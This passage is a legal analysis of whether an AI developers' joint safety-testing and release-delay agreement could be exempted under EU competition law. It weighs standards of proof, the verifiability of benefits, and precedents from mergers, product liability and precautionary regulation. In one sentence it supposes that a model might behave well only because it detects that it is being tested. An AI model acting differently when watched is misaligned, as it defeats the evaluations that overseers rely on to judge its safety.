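1. The joint tests find a fault that the model's own developer would have missed.
2. The repair removes the fault.
3. Without the repair, somebody would have used the fault to cause a catastrophe, or the model would have caused one itself.
4. No other model makes the same catastrophe possible anyway.

If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of being true, assuming that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the conclusion is unlikely even though each step is likely. The third step alone would probably defeat the claim, because the chance that a particular fault leads to a catastrophe is likely to be far below 80%. If a court accepts a lower probability of catastrophe as the benefit to be proved, the developers would do better to claim that than to claim that the agreement prevents a catastrophe.

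The *CK Telecoms* case settled whether a complicated prediction needs a higher standard of proof. In 2016, the Commission prohibited the mobile operator Three from buying its competitor O2, a merger that would have reduced the number of network operators in the United Kingdom from four to three. The General Court annulled the decision in 2020 because the Commission had not shown a "strong probability" of significant harm to competition. VBB, in *CK Telecoms* (2023), places that standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond a reasonable doubt".

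In July 2023 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside. The Commission only has to show that harm is more likely than not, with a "sufficiently cogent and consistent body of evidence". VBB explains that the complexity of a theory affects how plausible its predictions are but does not change the standard of proof. The Court confirmed this in 2024, when it upheld the ban on a merger of thyssenkrupp's and Tata's steelmaking businesses.

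The developers could use this reasoning if an authority argued that a claim as unusual as theirs needs exceptionally strong proof. Advocate General Kokott had advised in an earlier merger case that it would be inappropriate to require a prediction to be "very probable" or "particularly likely". But the European Union attributes the modest standard in merger cases partly to tight deadlines and the need to predict future events. An authority might answer that neither reason applies when a court examines an agreement years after the firms signed it.

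The merger cases also show that the best available explanation may not be likely enough. For example, a court might hear three accounts of what the agreement did. It gives a 40% chance to the developers' account, that the joint tests made the models much safer, 35% to the view that the developers would have found the faults on their own, and 25% to the view that the faults were harmless. The developers' account is the most likely of the three, but there is still a 60% chance that it is wrong.

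The developers also could not ask a court to presume that cooperation on safety reduces risk. The General Court had wanted the Commission to allow for "standard" efficiencies that supposedly come with every merger. The Court of Justice rejected this and held that firms must prove the efficiencies of their own merger, because allowing for standard ones would amount to a presumption in the firms' favour and make merger control less effective.

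### Is the law lopsided?

Firms can complain that the law treats harms and benefits differently. An authority may rely on harm that has not occurred and perhaps never will. The European Union lists several phrases the courts have used for how likely the harm must be under Article 101(1), including a "reasonable probability" of harm and an agreement "liable to have" an appreciable adverse impact on competition. In December 2024 the Court of Justice held, in a Latvian case about Kia car warranties, that an authority need not show actual effects if it establishes potential effects that are appreciable enough. For a restriction by object, it need not show any effects. Firms, however, must prove that the benefits they claim are likely and large enough.

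Much of this complaint confuses what a party has to prove with how convincingly it has to prove it. An engineer can prove beyond doubt that a bridge *might* collapse in a storm. Similarly, an authority that relies on potential harm still has to convince the court that the potential is real, and any doubt about that benefits the firms. The European Union maintains that the legal test and the standard of proof are different, though it concedes that the courts' wording in cases on dominant firms has been confusing on this point.

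Firms can also rely on benefits that have not occurred yet. GSK had used its pricing scheme for only seven months and could not point to any new medicine that resulted from it. The Court of Justice did not reject GSK's claim for that reason.

Firms have better information about the benefits, but another reason to make them prove those benefits is that they raise them in response to a case already made against them. In a 2015 judgment about a merger of stock exchanges, the General Court noted that merging firms raise efficiencies to counter the Commission's earlier finding of likely harm. Likewise, an exemption matters only once the authority or claimant has proved a restriction of competition.

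These replies do not remove the imbalance completely, because it is easier to prove that something could happen than that it probably will. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the developers' delay costs consumers €300 million, and a 40% chance that the joint tests prevent a cyberattack that would have cost the same consumers €1 billion. The expected cost is €120 million and the expected benefit is €400 million. But if a court accepts 40% as a reasonable probability of harm and then disregards the benefit because it is less likely than not, the agreement would be prohibited even though its expected benefit is more than three times its expected cost.

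The problem would arise mainly under the second condition, when the court compares the benefit with the harm. Developers could accept that potential harm is enough to establish a restriction, but argue that the court must then treat benefit and harm alike. It should not count the full €300 million of a loss that probably will not occur while counting only benefits that are more likely than not, and if it counts the loss at its expected value, it should do the same for the benefit. *GlaxoSmithKline* neither rules this out nor requires it, because the Court of Justice was asked how likely GSK's new medicines had to be, not how to weigh one uncertain outcome against another.

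## What makes a claimed benefit verifiable

Before a court can weigh an uncertain benefit against an uncertain harm, it needs evidence that it can check. The fullest account of what that evidence should cover is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004), whose title uses the old number of Article 101. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but firms can learn from them how the Commission will judge a claim. Under paragraph 51, firms must substantiate four points so that the Commission can verify them:

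1. the nature of the benefit
2. the link between the agreement and the benefit
3. how likely and how large the benefit is
4. how and when it will arise

### The nature of the benefit

Under paragraphs 49 and 52 the benefit has to be objective, so the firms' own opinion of it does not count. Savings that come merely from competing less do not count either. Firms that agree to produce less also spend less on production and marketing, but only they gain from that. The three developers therefore could not count whatever they save on computing and advertising while a model waits for its tests.

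Greater safety can be an objective benefit. In paragraph 70 the Commission gives the example of two firms that jointly develop a tyre made of cells. A puncture in one cell does not affect the others, so the tyre cannot collapse, and the Commission counts the extra safety as an efficiency gain. An AI model that no longer helps users attack a power grid is a safer product in much the same way.

For improvements of this kind, paragraph 57 requires firms to explain in detail what the improvement is and why it is an objective economic benefit. The developers could submit their test protocol, which defines the dangerous behaviours and the score a model needs to pass, together with an evaluator's report on each model before and after its repairs. They should write the protocol before they have any results, because choosing tests after seeing how the models perform can make almost any model look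 safer.

These documents would establish that a model is safer, which is a narrower claim than saying that a catastrophe is less likely. For tyres, accident statistics connect the two claims by recording how often punctures lead to crashes, but no such statistics exist for AI catastrophes.

### The link to the agreement

Paragraph 53 requires a causal link. The benefit should normally come from the activity the agreement is about, such as joint research or production. Under paragraph 54, the link must also normally be direct, because the Commission regards claims based on indirect effects, like GSK's, as generally "too uncertain and too remote".

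If the developers claim that joint tests find faults and that the agreement obliges them to repair those faults before release, the link between the agreement and lower risk is direct. A claim that the delay gives developers more time for safety work has the same weakness as GSK's claim.

The Commission might object that even the claim about joint tests is indirect, because a repaired fault prevents a catastrophe only if somebody would otherwise have exploited it. The developers could reasonably reply that repairing the fault lowers the risk immediately, just as fitting a better lock makes a burglary less likely even though the outcome also depends on burglars. By contrast, higher profits at GSK would have produced no medicines until the company decided to spend them on research.

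An incident log would be the most useful document. For each fault, it should record who found it, when, how serious it was, how the developer repaired it and whether the developer's own tests had missed it. Without that last record, the Commission can argue that the agreement added nothing. Each developer could deposit its own test results with an outside evaluator before the joint tests begin. The log would then show roughly which faults would have gone undetected without the agreement, although a developer might have found some of them later on its own.

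### Likelihood and magnitude

Paragraph 56 requires firms claiming cost savings to calculate or estimate the value of the savings "as accurately as reasonably possible" and to describe how they did so. The Commission is less demanding about other benefits, accepting in paragraph 103 that weighing improvements in quality takes value judgment and that precise values are hard to assign. Under paragraph 94, firms need to provide estimates and other data only as far as is reasonably possible in the circumstances.

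The developers need some idea of the benefit's size, though not an exact figure, because under paragraph 90 a greater restriction requires a greater benefit. Delaying the release of the best models by three months needs a greater benefit to justify it than joint tests that delay nothing.

Likelihood is the easier part of this test to prove, because records of earlier joint tests can support a forecast for the next model. To prove magnitude, the developers need the risk reduction (Δp), which is the fall in the probability of catastrophe that the agreement causes. No test protocol, incident log or evaluator's report contains this figure.

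Suppose a repair reduces how often a model helps with a certain dangerous request from 30% of attempts to 2%. A casual user who tries once is then over nine tenths less likely to succeed. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can try 50 times was almost certain to succeed at least once before the repair and still has a 64% chance afterwards (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), a reduction of little more than a third.

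To derive Δp from that, the developers would also have to know how many attackers would try, what else they could use, and how often a successful attempt would end in catastrophe. Experts can estimate these things, and the Commission could check their reasoning, but it would have no measurement to compare their estimates with. This is the only one of the four tests that the developers have no obvious way to meet.

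### How and when the benefit arises

If the firms have not yet fully carried out their agreement, paragraph 58 requires them to substantiate when the benefits will begin. The three developers could do this with their release schedule, repair records and the dates on which each model passed its second test. The risk reduction would begin when a repaired model goes on sale in place of a faulty one and last as long as people use that model.

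A benefit may arrive later than the harm, but paragraph 87 then requires it to be larger, to make up for what consumers lose in the meantime. Paragraph 88 requires firms to discount future benefits, because saving €100 today is worth more than saving €100 in a year. The discount rate must reflect inflation and lost interest. At 4% a year, a benefit worth €100 million in ten years counts as about €68 million today.

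Discounting would hardly affect a claim that joint tests make this year's models safer. It would matter more for a coordinated pause if the developers argue that the pause gives researchers time to solve problems that will only become dangerous in much later models. The developers would also find it harder to explain how that benefit will arise, because they cannot name the solution in advance.

In paragraph 89, the Commission gives another tyre example, in which an agreement between two manufacturers brings a much safer tyre to market three years earlier but also lets them raise prices by 5%. The Commission thinks the earlier access probably outweighs the price increase. Under the developers' agreement, by contrast, consumers get the safer product later than they would have got the less safe one.

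### "Objective, concrete and verifiable"

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) restate these requirements in a chapter on agreements that pursue sustainability goals such as less pollution. A benefit must be "objective, concrete and verifiable", so firms cannot simply assume it. If they claim to have improved a product, they must be able to demonstrate the exact characteristics of the improvement. Firms that claim to reduce water contamination must be able to explain exactly how the agreement does so and estimate the size of the reduction.

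The developers might not be able to present their agreement as a sustainability agreement, but they should still expect to have to show that its benefits are verifiable. The Commission takes the word "verifiable" from paragraph 56 of its 2004 guidelines, which cover agreements of every kind. The developers could explain how joint tests reduce risk about as precisely as a manufacturer could explain how a new process keeps chemicals out of a river. Unlike the developers, though, the manufacturer can also measure the effect by sampling the water before and after the change.

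The 2023 guidelines are more accommodating towards what the Commission calls collective benefits, which reach a wider part of society than the product's customers. A lower risk of catastrophe fits that description. Firms must describe such a benefit clearly, provide evidence that it has occurred or is likely to occur, and say who receives it. They must also show that their own customers share in the benefit and that this share outweighs the harm done to them. The Commission considers reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations particularly valuable, so a government institute's assessment of the joint tests might persuade it more than the developers' own. It also accepts surveys of what customers would pay as evidence for some benefits.

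Where no data allow a quantitative analysis, the European Commission may consider other evidence, as long as it shows a "clearly identifiable positive impact" on consumers that is not marginal. Being able to use other evidence could help the developers a great deal, but their case could still fail if the impact is considered marginal. If the agreement lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in ten thousand, the change in probability looks marginal, but the change in expected harm may be large. The guidelines do not specify which of these changes counts. The Commission acknowledges that it has little experience of measuring collective benefits and promises more guidance once it has dealt with concrete cases.

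It also warns that an agreement with few members may achieve little. If only two of ten washing machine makers give up their most polluting models, customers can switch to the other eight. The three developers face the same objection if other companies sell equally capable models without the tests. The Commission notes that low coverage also limits the harm to competition, but that would not help the developers prove they had reduced the risk.

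### Checking compliance and checking the benefit

Anthropic called for a slowdown in which each laboratory could verify that the others were keeping their promises. But to qualify for the exemption, the developers have to verify that keeping those promises makes a catastrophe less likely.

The agreement might not have reduced the risk even if an outside evaluator with access to all three laboratories confirms perfect compliance. Perfect compliance means that every model above the capability level waited for the joint tests and every developer repaired every fault before release. The tests might cover the wrong dangers, or a model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. The agreement restricts only releases, so each developer could have gone on using its untested model internally, perhaps to build the next one. The delay might even have increased the risk if customers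 moved to a less careful competitor.

In the Commission's water example, too, an inspector can confirm that every factory along a river has installed a filter, but whether the river is cleaner depends on what the filters remove and whether the pollution came from those factories.

Compliance with the agreement is easier to verify than its benefit because the parties' conduct leaves records that an evaluator can compare with the agreement's text. The benefit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the agreement. More inspectors and stricter audits would improve the evidence of compliance, but no inspection of the laboratories can show what would have happened otherwise.

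The parties still need evidence of compliance, because an agreement they ignore produces no benefits. If the evaluator found that one developer had released two models untested, the other parties' case would be much weaker. The European Commission also considers a sustainability standard more likely to achieve its goal if it comes with a system for monitoring compliance.

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) was an early attempt to apply EU competition law, including Article 101(3), to cooperation between AI companies. It looked for ways to reconcile a range of proposals for responsible development with the competition rules. One was OpenAI's promise that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Outsiders could probably tell whether OpenAI had kept that promise, but they would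 find it much harder to tell whether ending the race had made the resulting system safer. There might be no joint tests to provide even partial evidence.

### The dispute over uncertain benefits in merger control

Merging companies have long complained that the Commission makes benefits too hard to verify, and in 2026 it revised its merger guidelines partly in response. Under the old guidelines, from 2004, the Commission had to be "reasonably certain" that a benefit would occur, and it gave a benefit less weight the later it was expected. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Merging for Competitiveness*, the Commission has never approved a merger on the ground that its benefits outweighed a significant harm to competition.

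In February 2026 the European Round Table for Industry, a forum for the heads of large European companies, proposed that the Commission accept benefits that are more likely than not to occur, and stop discounting them merely because they take years to appear (ERT, 2026). It also wanted the Commission to accept qualitative evidence, including business plans and board presentations, for long-term benefits such as innovation. If doubts remained, the companies could make commitments, such as a minimum level of research spending, and the Commission could monitor them after the merger.

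ERT's main argument is that the old rules, without good reason, trusted forecasts about innovation more when they counted against a merger than when they counted in its favour. When Dow and DuPont merged, for example, the Commission made them sell research assets based on a forecast that they would innovate less. ERT also cites a study of merger decisions from 2012 to 2023, which found that the Commission's most common reason for rejecting claimed benefits was that they were not verifiable enough.

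The argument from fairness is stronger than the legal one. In *CK Telecoms*, the Court of Justice set the same standard of proof for prohibiting a merger as for allowing it. ERT infers from this that harms and benefits must also meet the same standard, but that is a different comparison, and the Court insisted that the companies prove the benefits of their own merger.

Consumer groups wanted the Commission to be stricter. In *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, published by the European consumer organisation BEUC, Barbini and Renié (2026) argue that mergers have on average led to less innovation and higher markups. An average does not prove any particular company's forecast wrong, but it is a good reason not to accept promises of innovation just because they sound plausible.

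The Commission's draft, published on 30 April, moved much closer to industry's position. Companies would present a "theory of benefit" to set against the Commission's theory of harm, and Wolters Kluwer's *Efficiencies in the Draft EU Merger Guidelines* quotes a passage requiring both sides to meet the same standard of evidence. The research centre ICLE welcomed this symmetry but worried that the draft pursued too many goals for decisions to be predictable.

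The draft guidelines still required merging companies to substantiate the benefits they claimed. White & Case's *The European Commission's new draft Merger Guidelines* reports that the Commission singled out as persuasive internal documents from the time and corroboration by third parties. Dechert's *Proposed Merger Guidelines Signal an Evolution in EU Merger Control* describes more flexibility on timing and quantification for long-term benefits, with no fixed limit on how late they may arrive. Mondaq's *Draft EU merger guidelines formalising a decade of enforcement practice* points out that the "more likely than not" standard applied to the Commission's overall conclusion about a merger, not to each fact or piece of evidence.

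The Commission adopted the final merger guidelines on 7 December 2026, and they apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027. According to B.T.'s *EU åbner for større virksomhedsfusioner for at konkurrere globalt* (2026), they give more weight to long-term gains in innovation, investment, resilience and sustainability. The Commission can still block mergers that would harm competition and raise prices. Connect Europe, a telecoms association, welcomed the change in *New EU Merger Guidelines must turn Europe's competitiveness ambitions into economic reality* but wants to see it applied in actual decisions.

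The new guidelines do not cover agreements between competitors, so AI developers could cite them only by analogy. ERT weakens that analogy by arguing that Article 101(3) is more restrictive than merger control because it is an exception to a Treaty prohibition. Developers also need ERT's central demand less, since *GlaxoSmithKline* already lets them rely on benefits that are more likely than not to occur.

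Later monitoring would help AI developers less than it helps merging companies. If a telecoms company promises to extend its network, the Commission can later check whether people in those areas have coverage. If developers promise to test their models and repair the faults, the Commission can check that they did so, but not how far the risk of catastrophe fell. The added weight given to resilience in merger review may be more useful to developers, because a merger that makes supplies more resilient also protects people against something that may never happen. The first merger decisions on such claims could help developers understand what proof the Commission accepts for such benefits.

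## Whether a risk that has never materialised can be proved

The three developers can document the faults they repaired, but not a catastrophe that never happened. Under *GlaxoSmithKline*, they only have to show that the benefit of their agreement is more likely than not. Whether they can meet that standard depends on which benefit they claim.

### Preventing a catastrophe or making one less likely

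The developers could claim that their agreement prevented a catastrophe, but they would then have to prove that one would probably have happened without it. They could instead claim that the agreement made a catastrophe less likely. The benefit would then be the lower risk, which exists even if no catastrophe would have happened without the agreement.

Nobody can prove that an agreement prevented a catastrophe when the catastrophe was a tail risk, meaning a very harmful event with a low probability. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe without the agreement, and the agreement removes the danger completely. There is still a 95% chance that it prevented nothing, because no catastrophe would have happened anyway. The chance that an agreement prevents a catastrophe cannot exceed the chance that the catastrophe would have happened without it, so the claim of prevention fails whenever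 that chance is below one half. Better evidence would not help, because even a court that was certain of the 5% figure would have to conclude that the agreement probably prevented nothing. The result is the same whether the catastrophe would have killed ten people or ten million.

A court can find that a risk fell even if the catastrophe was always unlikely. For example, it can be 90% sure that a repair cut the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 4%. The reduction is only one percentage point, but the standard of proof applies to the court's confidence that the reduction happened, and 90% is well above one half.

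Courts rarely have to choose between these claims for ordinary safety products. Suppose a safer tyre prevents one serious crash for every 100,000 tyres sold. Almost no buyer will be saved by it, but the manufacturers can expect ten million tyres to prevent about a hundred crashes. They could prove both that the tyre lowers each driver's risk and that it prevents crashes. AI developers cannot rely on an average across customers in this way, because a catastrophe would hit all their customers together or not at all.

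This comparison also supports treating a lower risk as a benefit. Each tyre buyer gets a slightly smaller chance of a crash, and each customer of the three developers would get a slightly smaller chance of dying in a catastrophe. It would be odd to count only the tyre buyers' lower risk as a benefit merely because the AI customers' risks are linked.

### A 30% chance of a small reduction

Even a claim about risk can fail if the developers word it badly. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the joint tests catch the faults that matter, in which case the agreement lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. There is a 70% chance that the tests look for the wrong dangers and the agreement does nothing. The expected reduction is

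0.3 × 1/1,000 + 0.7 × 0 = 3/10,000.

Yet the agreement probably has no effect. Whether the developers can prove their benefit therefore depends on which of these claims they have to prove:

| Claim | Chance that it is true | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement prevents a catastrophe | 3 in 10,000 | Fails |
| The agreement lowers the risk of catastrophe | 30% | Fails |
| On the available evidence, the agreement lowers the expected risk by 3 in 10,000 | Above 50% if the evidence for both figures is convincing | Succeeds |

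The last two claims use "risk" in different senses. In one, risk is a fact about the world, which the tests either changed or did not. In the other, it also reflects uncertainty about whether the tests work. Insurers use the second sense. If 30% of fire alarms of a certain type work and nobody can tell which, an insurer could still charge slightly less for every house that has one.

Asking only whether an agreement probably works can favour the less useful agreement. Suppose another agreement has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 100,000 and otherwise does nothing. It probably works, but its expected reduction is only 6 in a million, a fiftieth of the first agreement's.

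The result could also depend on how the developers group their tests into agreements. Suppose they agree on three kinds of test, each with an independent 30% chance of lowering the risk. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A single agreement covering all three would therefore probably lower the risk, but if there were a separate agreement for each kind, each would probably not. An authority might avoid this result by examining each kind of test on its own, since every restriction has to be indispensable, but then it might reject all three.

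The main argument against accepting an expected reduction is that it allows speculation. A firm could assign a 1% chance to a theory nobody can test, multiply it by the harm from an enormous disaster, and arrive at an expected benefit larger than any harm to consumers. A court can guard against this by requiring convincing evidence for each figure. If the joint tests had found relevant faults in 6 of 20 comparable models, the 30% figure would have some basis, but the developers would find the 1 in 1,000 figure much harder to support.

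The parties would also have to include the chance that the agreement does harm. If there is a 10% chance that it drives customers to less careful competitors and so raises the risk by 2 in 1,000, the expected reduction falls from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the increase were 4 in 1,000, the agreement would raise the risk on average.

### No EU ruling settles the question

No EU court appears to have decided whether a lower probability of harm is enough for the exemption. Article 101(3) can be read to mean that it is, because an agreement only has to "contribute" to progress.

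*GlaxoSmithKline* gives the developers some support, because the advantage GSK claimed was more research, which makes a new medicine more likely but does not guarantee one. However, a large drug company runs many projects, so enough extra money would probably lead to a new medicine eventually. As with the tyres, the judges therefore did not have to decide whether a better chance is enough without an actual result.

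The Commission came closer to the question in 1978, when it refused to exempt a joint venture in black powder, an explosive, between the British company ICI and the German company Wasag. One possible benefit was a more secure supply, which would protect against a shortage that might never occur. The Commission held that this benefit was not sufficient when manufacturers had considerable unused capacity. That capacity made a shortage unlikely, and the Commission did not object that none had occurred. The three developers could expect a similar finding if other safeguards already made a catastrophe very unlikely.

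If a court followed the draft merger guidelines of April 2026 and applied the standard of proof only to its overall conclusion, the 30% chance that the tests work would be one input into that conclusion, and the developers would not have to show that the chance exceeds 50%. But those guidelines concern mergers, and a court could still treat "the agreement lowers the risk" as the conclusion that must meet the standard.

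### Pacemakers with a raised risk of failure

The Court of Justice has accepted a raised probability of harm as sufficient in product liability. EU Law Radar sets out the facts in *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH*. Two patients in Germany had received pacemakers of the same type. Five years later the manufacturer issued an urgent safety warning, and surgeons replaced both devices. The patients' health insurer sued the importer, with expert evidence that this model was 17 to 20 times more likely than normal to fail early. The importer replied that nobody had established whether these two pacemakers were faulty.

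If the insurer had needed to prove a fault in each device, it would probably have lost. Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary pacemakers fails early. At twenty times that rate, only 2% of the affected model would fail early, so any one of them would be 98% likely to be sound.

In March 2015 the Court ruled that the insurer did not need that proof. Under the EU's product liability directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Sanchez-Graells, in *Don't skip a beat*, quotes the Court's reasoning that patients who depend on a pacemaker can expect a particularly high level of safety, and that a failure could do them abnormal damage. If devices in the same series have a potential defect, a court may therefore treat them all as defective without proof that the patient's own device is faulty. The importer was also liable for the cost of the replacement surgery.

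The developers could argue that an AI model with a serious fault is likewise unsafe, even if the fault will probably never cause a catastrophe. If so, customers would get a real benefit as soon as the repaired model went on sale. Sanchez-Graells takes the judgment to mean that the threshold for liability falls as the potential damage rises, which would help the developers because the damage they claim to prevent is catastrophic.

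Bergkamp (2015), in *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test*, suggested that the Court's test might be defective. West (2015), in *Defective Products*, reads the ruling narrowly, limiting it to products with peculiar functions and an abnormally high potential for damage, used by vulnerable people. That reading fits the judgment, because the Court relied on what pacemakers do and who needs them. A frontier AI model has an abnormal potential for damage, but most of its users do not depend on it to stay alive.

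The pacemaker case differs from the developers' case even more in its evidence than in its products. Experts can calculate that a pacemaker is 17 to 20 times more likely to fail early only if they know how often pacemakers fail. The developers have no record of catastrophes from which to calculate such a figure. The Court relaxed what the insurer had to prove about the two patients' devices, but not what it had to prove about the series.

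Product liability law also has a different purpose. It protects people from dangerous products by making firms pay, whereas the exemption would let firms keep a restriction that leaves their customers worse off in some way. A court could accept weaker proof from injured patients than from competitors seeking the exemption without contradicting itself. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026, makes this difference clearer. According to the European Parliament's summary, it makes proof easier for claimants, who in some difficult cases need only prove that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. AI developers would usually be the defendants in such cases.

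The ruling also covered implantable defibrillators, for which the manufacturer had recommended only deactivating a magnetic switch. The Court left the German courts to decide whether that was enough or whether surgeons had to replace the device. A competition authority could ask a similar question about indispensability, because even if a fault clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, the developers might be able to disable the dangerous function and release the rest of the model on time.

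### Exemptions for research that might fail

The closest examples in competition law are agreements on joint research. The European Commission's list of past decisions includes a January 1979 exemption, with conditions and obligations, for the drug companies Beecham and Parke, Davis. The results of their joint research were uncertain, as is usual in drug research, but the Commission did not require a successful medicine before granting the exemption.

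The Commission took a similar approach in 1988 to the tyre makers Continental and Michelin, which wanted to develop a tyre that could keep running after a puncture. It found that their agreement restricted competition, partly because each company gave up work on its own system. It granted an exemption even though the tyre still needed work. Continental could not have solved the technical problems alone without considerable delay, and the benefit to consumers was the *possibility* of a safer tyre.

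The block exemption for joint research applies the same idea to a whole category of agreements. In its 2010 regulation, the European Commission (2010) limited the exemption to agreements that it could assume "with sufficient certainty" to meet the four conditions. A 2023 regulation has since replaced the 2010 one. This certainty is about research agreements of that kind, not the success of each project, so partners do not lose the exemption just because their experiments fail.

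A drug project with a 10% chance of success will probably produce no drug, but it can still promote technical progress. This is the strongest support in competition law for treating a better chance of a good outcome as a benefit. It also suggests the developers should emphasise what their joint tests discover. Learning that a model can help someone attack a power grid is technical progress of a kind, whether or not anyone would have used the model for such an attack.

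The benefits of joint research are easier to prove than those of a safety agreement. After some years, it is clear whether a project to develop a new tyre has produced one, but the absence of a catastrophe does not show whether a safety agreement worked. The Commission can also look at many research projects and conclude that cooperation tends to produce benefits, which nobody can do for agreements against AI catastrophes.

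The restrictions also differ. Under the 2010 regulation, joint research that stops short of industrial application generally does not restrict competition, though it may if the partners agree not to do other research in the same field. The three developers could therefore probably study failures together. The research examples are much weaker support for holding back finished models for three months.

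### Acting on an uncertain risk

EU law deals most directly with uncertain risks through the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to protect health, safety or the environment before scientists have established how serious a danger is.

The leading case, *Pfizer*, concerned a harm that lay largely in the future. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance on to people, making important medicines less effective. Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of the four, virginiamycin, and asked the Court of First Instance to annul the ban.

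The company had some scientific support. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had banned it first (Segnana, *The Precautionary Principle*, 2002). Danish doctors did not yet use the related medicines to treat people. Before making a full assessment, the committee wanted figures on how much resistance animals passed on.

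The court upheld the ban in 2002. It held that authorities do not need conclusive evidence that a risk is real, because waiting until the harm occurred would defeat the purpose of the principle. They still need a scientific assessment and may not rely on "mere conjecture". The EU institutions could cite three studies linking the use of such antibiotics in animals to resistance in people, and resistance is virtually irreversible once it has spread.

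The courts applied the same approach to insecticides that may harm bees. In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides after the European Food Safety Authority found high acute risks to bees and many gaps in the data. The manufacturers Bayer and Syngenta challenged the restrictions and lost in the General Court in 2018. Bayer lost its appeal in 2021, according to PAN Europe, a campaign group that took part in the case.

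In its judgment, available on BAILII, the General Court defines risk as the "degree of probability" that accepting a practice will harm interests the law protects. This definition helps the developers argue that lowering the probability is valuable in itself, because an agreement that does so reduces the risk even if the harm would never have occurred.

The judges also accepted a gap in the evidence similar to the developers'. Everyone agreed that danger to individual bees was correlated with danger to the colony, but scientists did not know how many bees had to die before the colony was in danger. In *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the Commission could act before that number was known. The developers know that some faults make a catastrophe easier to cause, but not how much each fault adds to its probability. Their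 position is weaker, however, because an authority could dispute that a particular fault adds anything to it.

To stay on the right side of the line between uncertainty and conjecture, the developers could follow the Commission's method for scientific risk assessment, which the General Court quotes:

1. Identify the hazard. The joint tests might show that a model can find and exploit weaknesses in the software that controls a power grid.
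2. Describe how severe the harm could be. Engineers could estimate how long the power would be out and for how many people.
3. Estimate exposure. For an AI model, that means how many people would have access to it and how many of them might try such an attack.
4. Combine these findings into an estimate of the probability and severity of the harm, with its uncertainties.

The evidence will probably weaken after the first step. A fault that independent testers can reproduce, with a plausible account of how an attacker would use it, is more than conjecture, but a general worry that a future model might behave dangerously in a way nobody has yet observed is much closer to conjecture.

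### What precaution does not prove

Even a good risk assessment would not be enough for the exemption, because the standard of proof is lower for authorities acting under the precautionary principle than for firms relying on Article 101(3). To restrict an approved pesticide, the Commission needs solid and convincing evidence that raises *reasonable doubt* about whether the substance meets the approval criteria. The manufacturer must then show that it does. A 20% chance that a pesticide is destroying bee colonies might well be a reasonable doubt, but firms that could show only a 20% chance that their agreement lowers the risk of catastrophe would not meet the balance of probabilities, unless the court accepted an expected reduction in that risk as the benefit.

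In its method, the Commission also allows authorities to assume the worst case where data are missing, although it acknowledges that several such assumptions together exaggerate the real risk. That can be sensible for an authority that wants to avoid underestimating a danger. But if the developers did the same, they would exaggerate the benefit of their agreement, and a court would have good reason to reject their figure.

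The judges have also demanded much stronger proof that a safeguard works than that a danger exists. In an earlier pesticide case they required proof beyond reasonable doubt that limits on a substance's use would keep it within the safety requirements. The developers would not have to meet that test, because they do not claim that their agreement makes AI completely safe. But they do claim that a safeguard works, and convincing a court that AI is dangerous would not establish that a three-month delay with joint tests makes it less dangerous.

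Anyone who relies on precaution must still consider the downsides of a restriction. On the day it upheld the neonicotinoid restrictions, the General Court largely annulled restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not first assessed their impact, according to the press release *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (General Court of the European Union, 2018). Developers who ignored how a delay would harm consumers could hardly expect more lenient treatment.

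### Can private firms rely on precaution?

The strongest objection to these comparisons with risk regulation is that the precautionary principle gives power to public bodies, not to private firms. How much risk society should accept is a political choice, and the General Court leaves it to the responsible institutions. In *Pfizer*, the court did not allow even independent experts to make that choice. It held, in a passage Segnana quotes, that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". Competitors who might profit from a delay have a weaker claim to that authority than scientists.

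The courts also give public institutions broad discretion and intervene only if an institution has made a manifest error. If firms had the same freedom, an industry could agree to hold back any new product by citing an uncertain danger, and customers would have to prove that the fear was plainly unreasonable. The carmakers that delayed cleaner exhaust technology, for example, might have cited a safety reason for the delay.

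The developers can reply that the EU's legislators have already decided that this risk needs to be reduced, so they are not asking to decide how much risk is acceptable. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread at scale.

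The word "foreseeable" means that a systemic risk does not need to have caused any harm yet. The Act also defines risk in general as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a provider that lowers the probability has reduced the risk. Its preamble mentions attacks with chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over a model. Since the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, an authority could not easily dismiss the whole subject as conjecture.

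This is a good reply to the objection that the developers have invented a public goal for themselves, but it does not prove their case. Legislators can require precautions without establishing how large a risk is. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harms far smaller than a catastrophe, so a model can meet it without any real chance of killing millions of people. The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold is a convenient way to decide which models need attention, but it does not measure how dangerous they are.

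An authority could even use the Act against the developers. The legislators considered systemic risk and chose separate duties for each provider, supervised by the Commission's AI Office. They did not authorise competitors to delay products together. The developers could answer that the Act sets minimum duties and does not rule out further precautions. The Act also allows the AI Office to invite providers to help draw up codes of practice, so it provides for some joint work on these risks. But that work is part of a public process, unlike a private agreement on when to sell.

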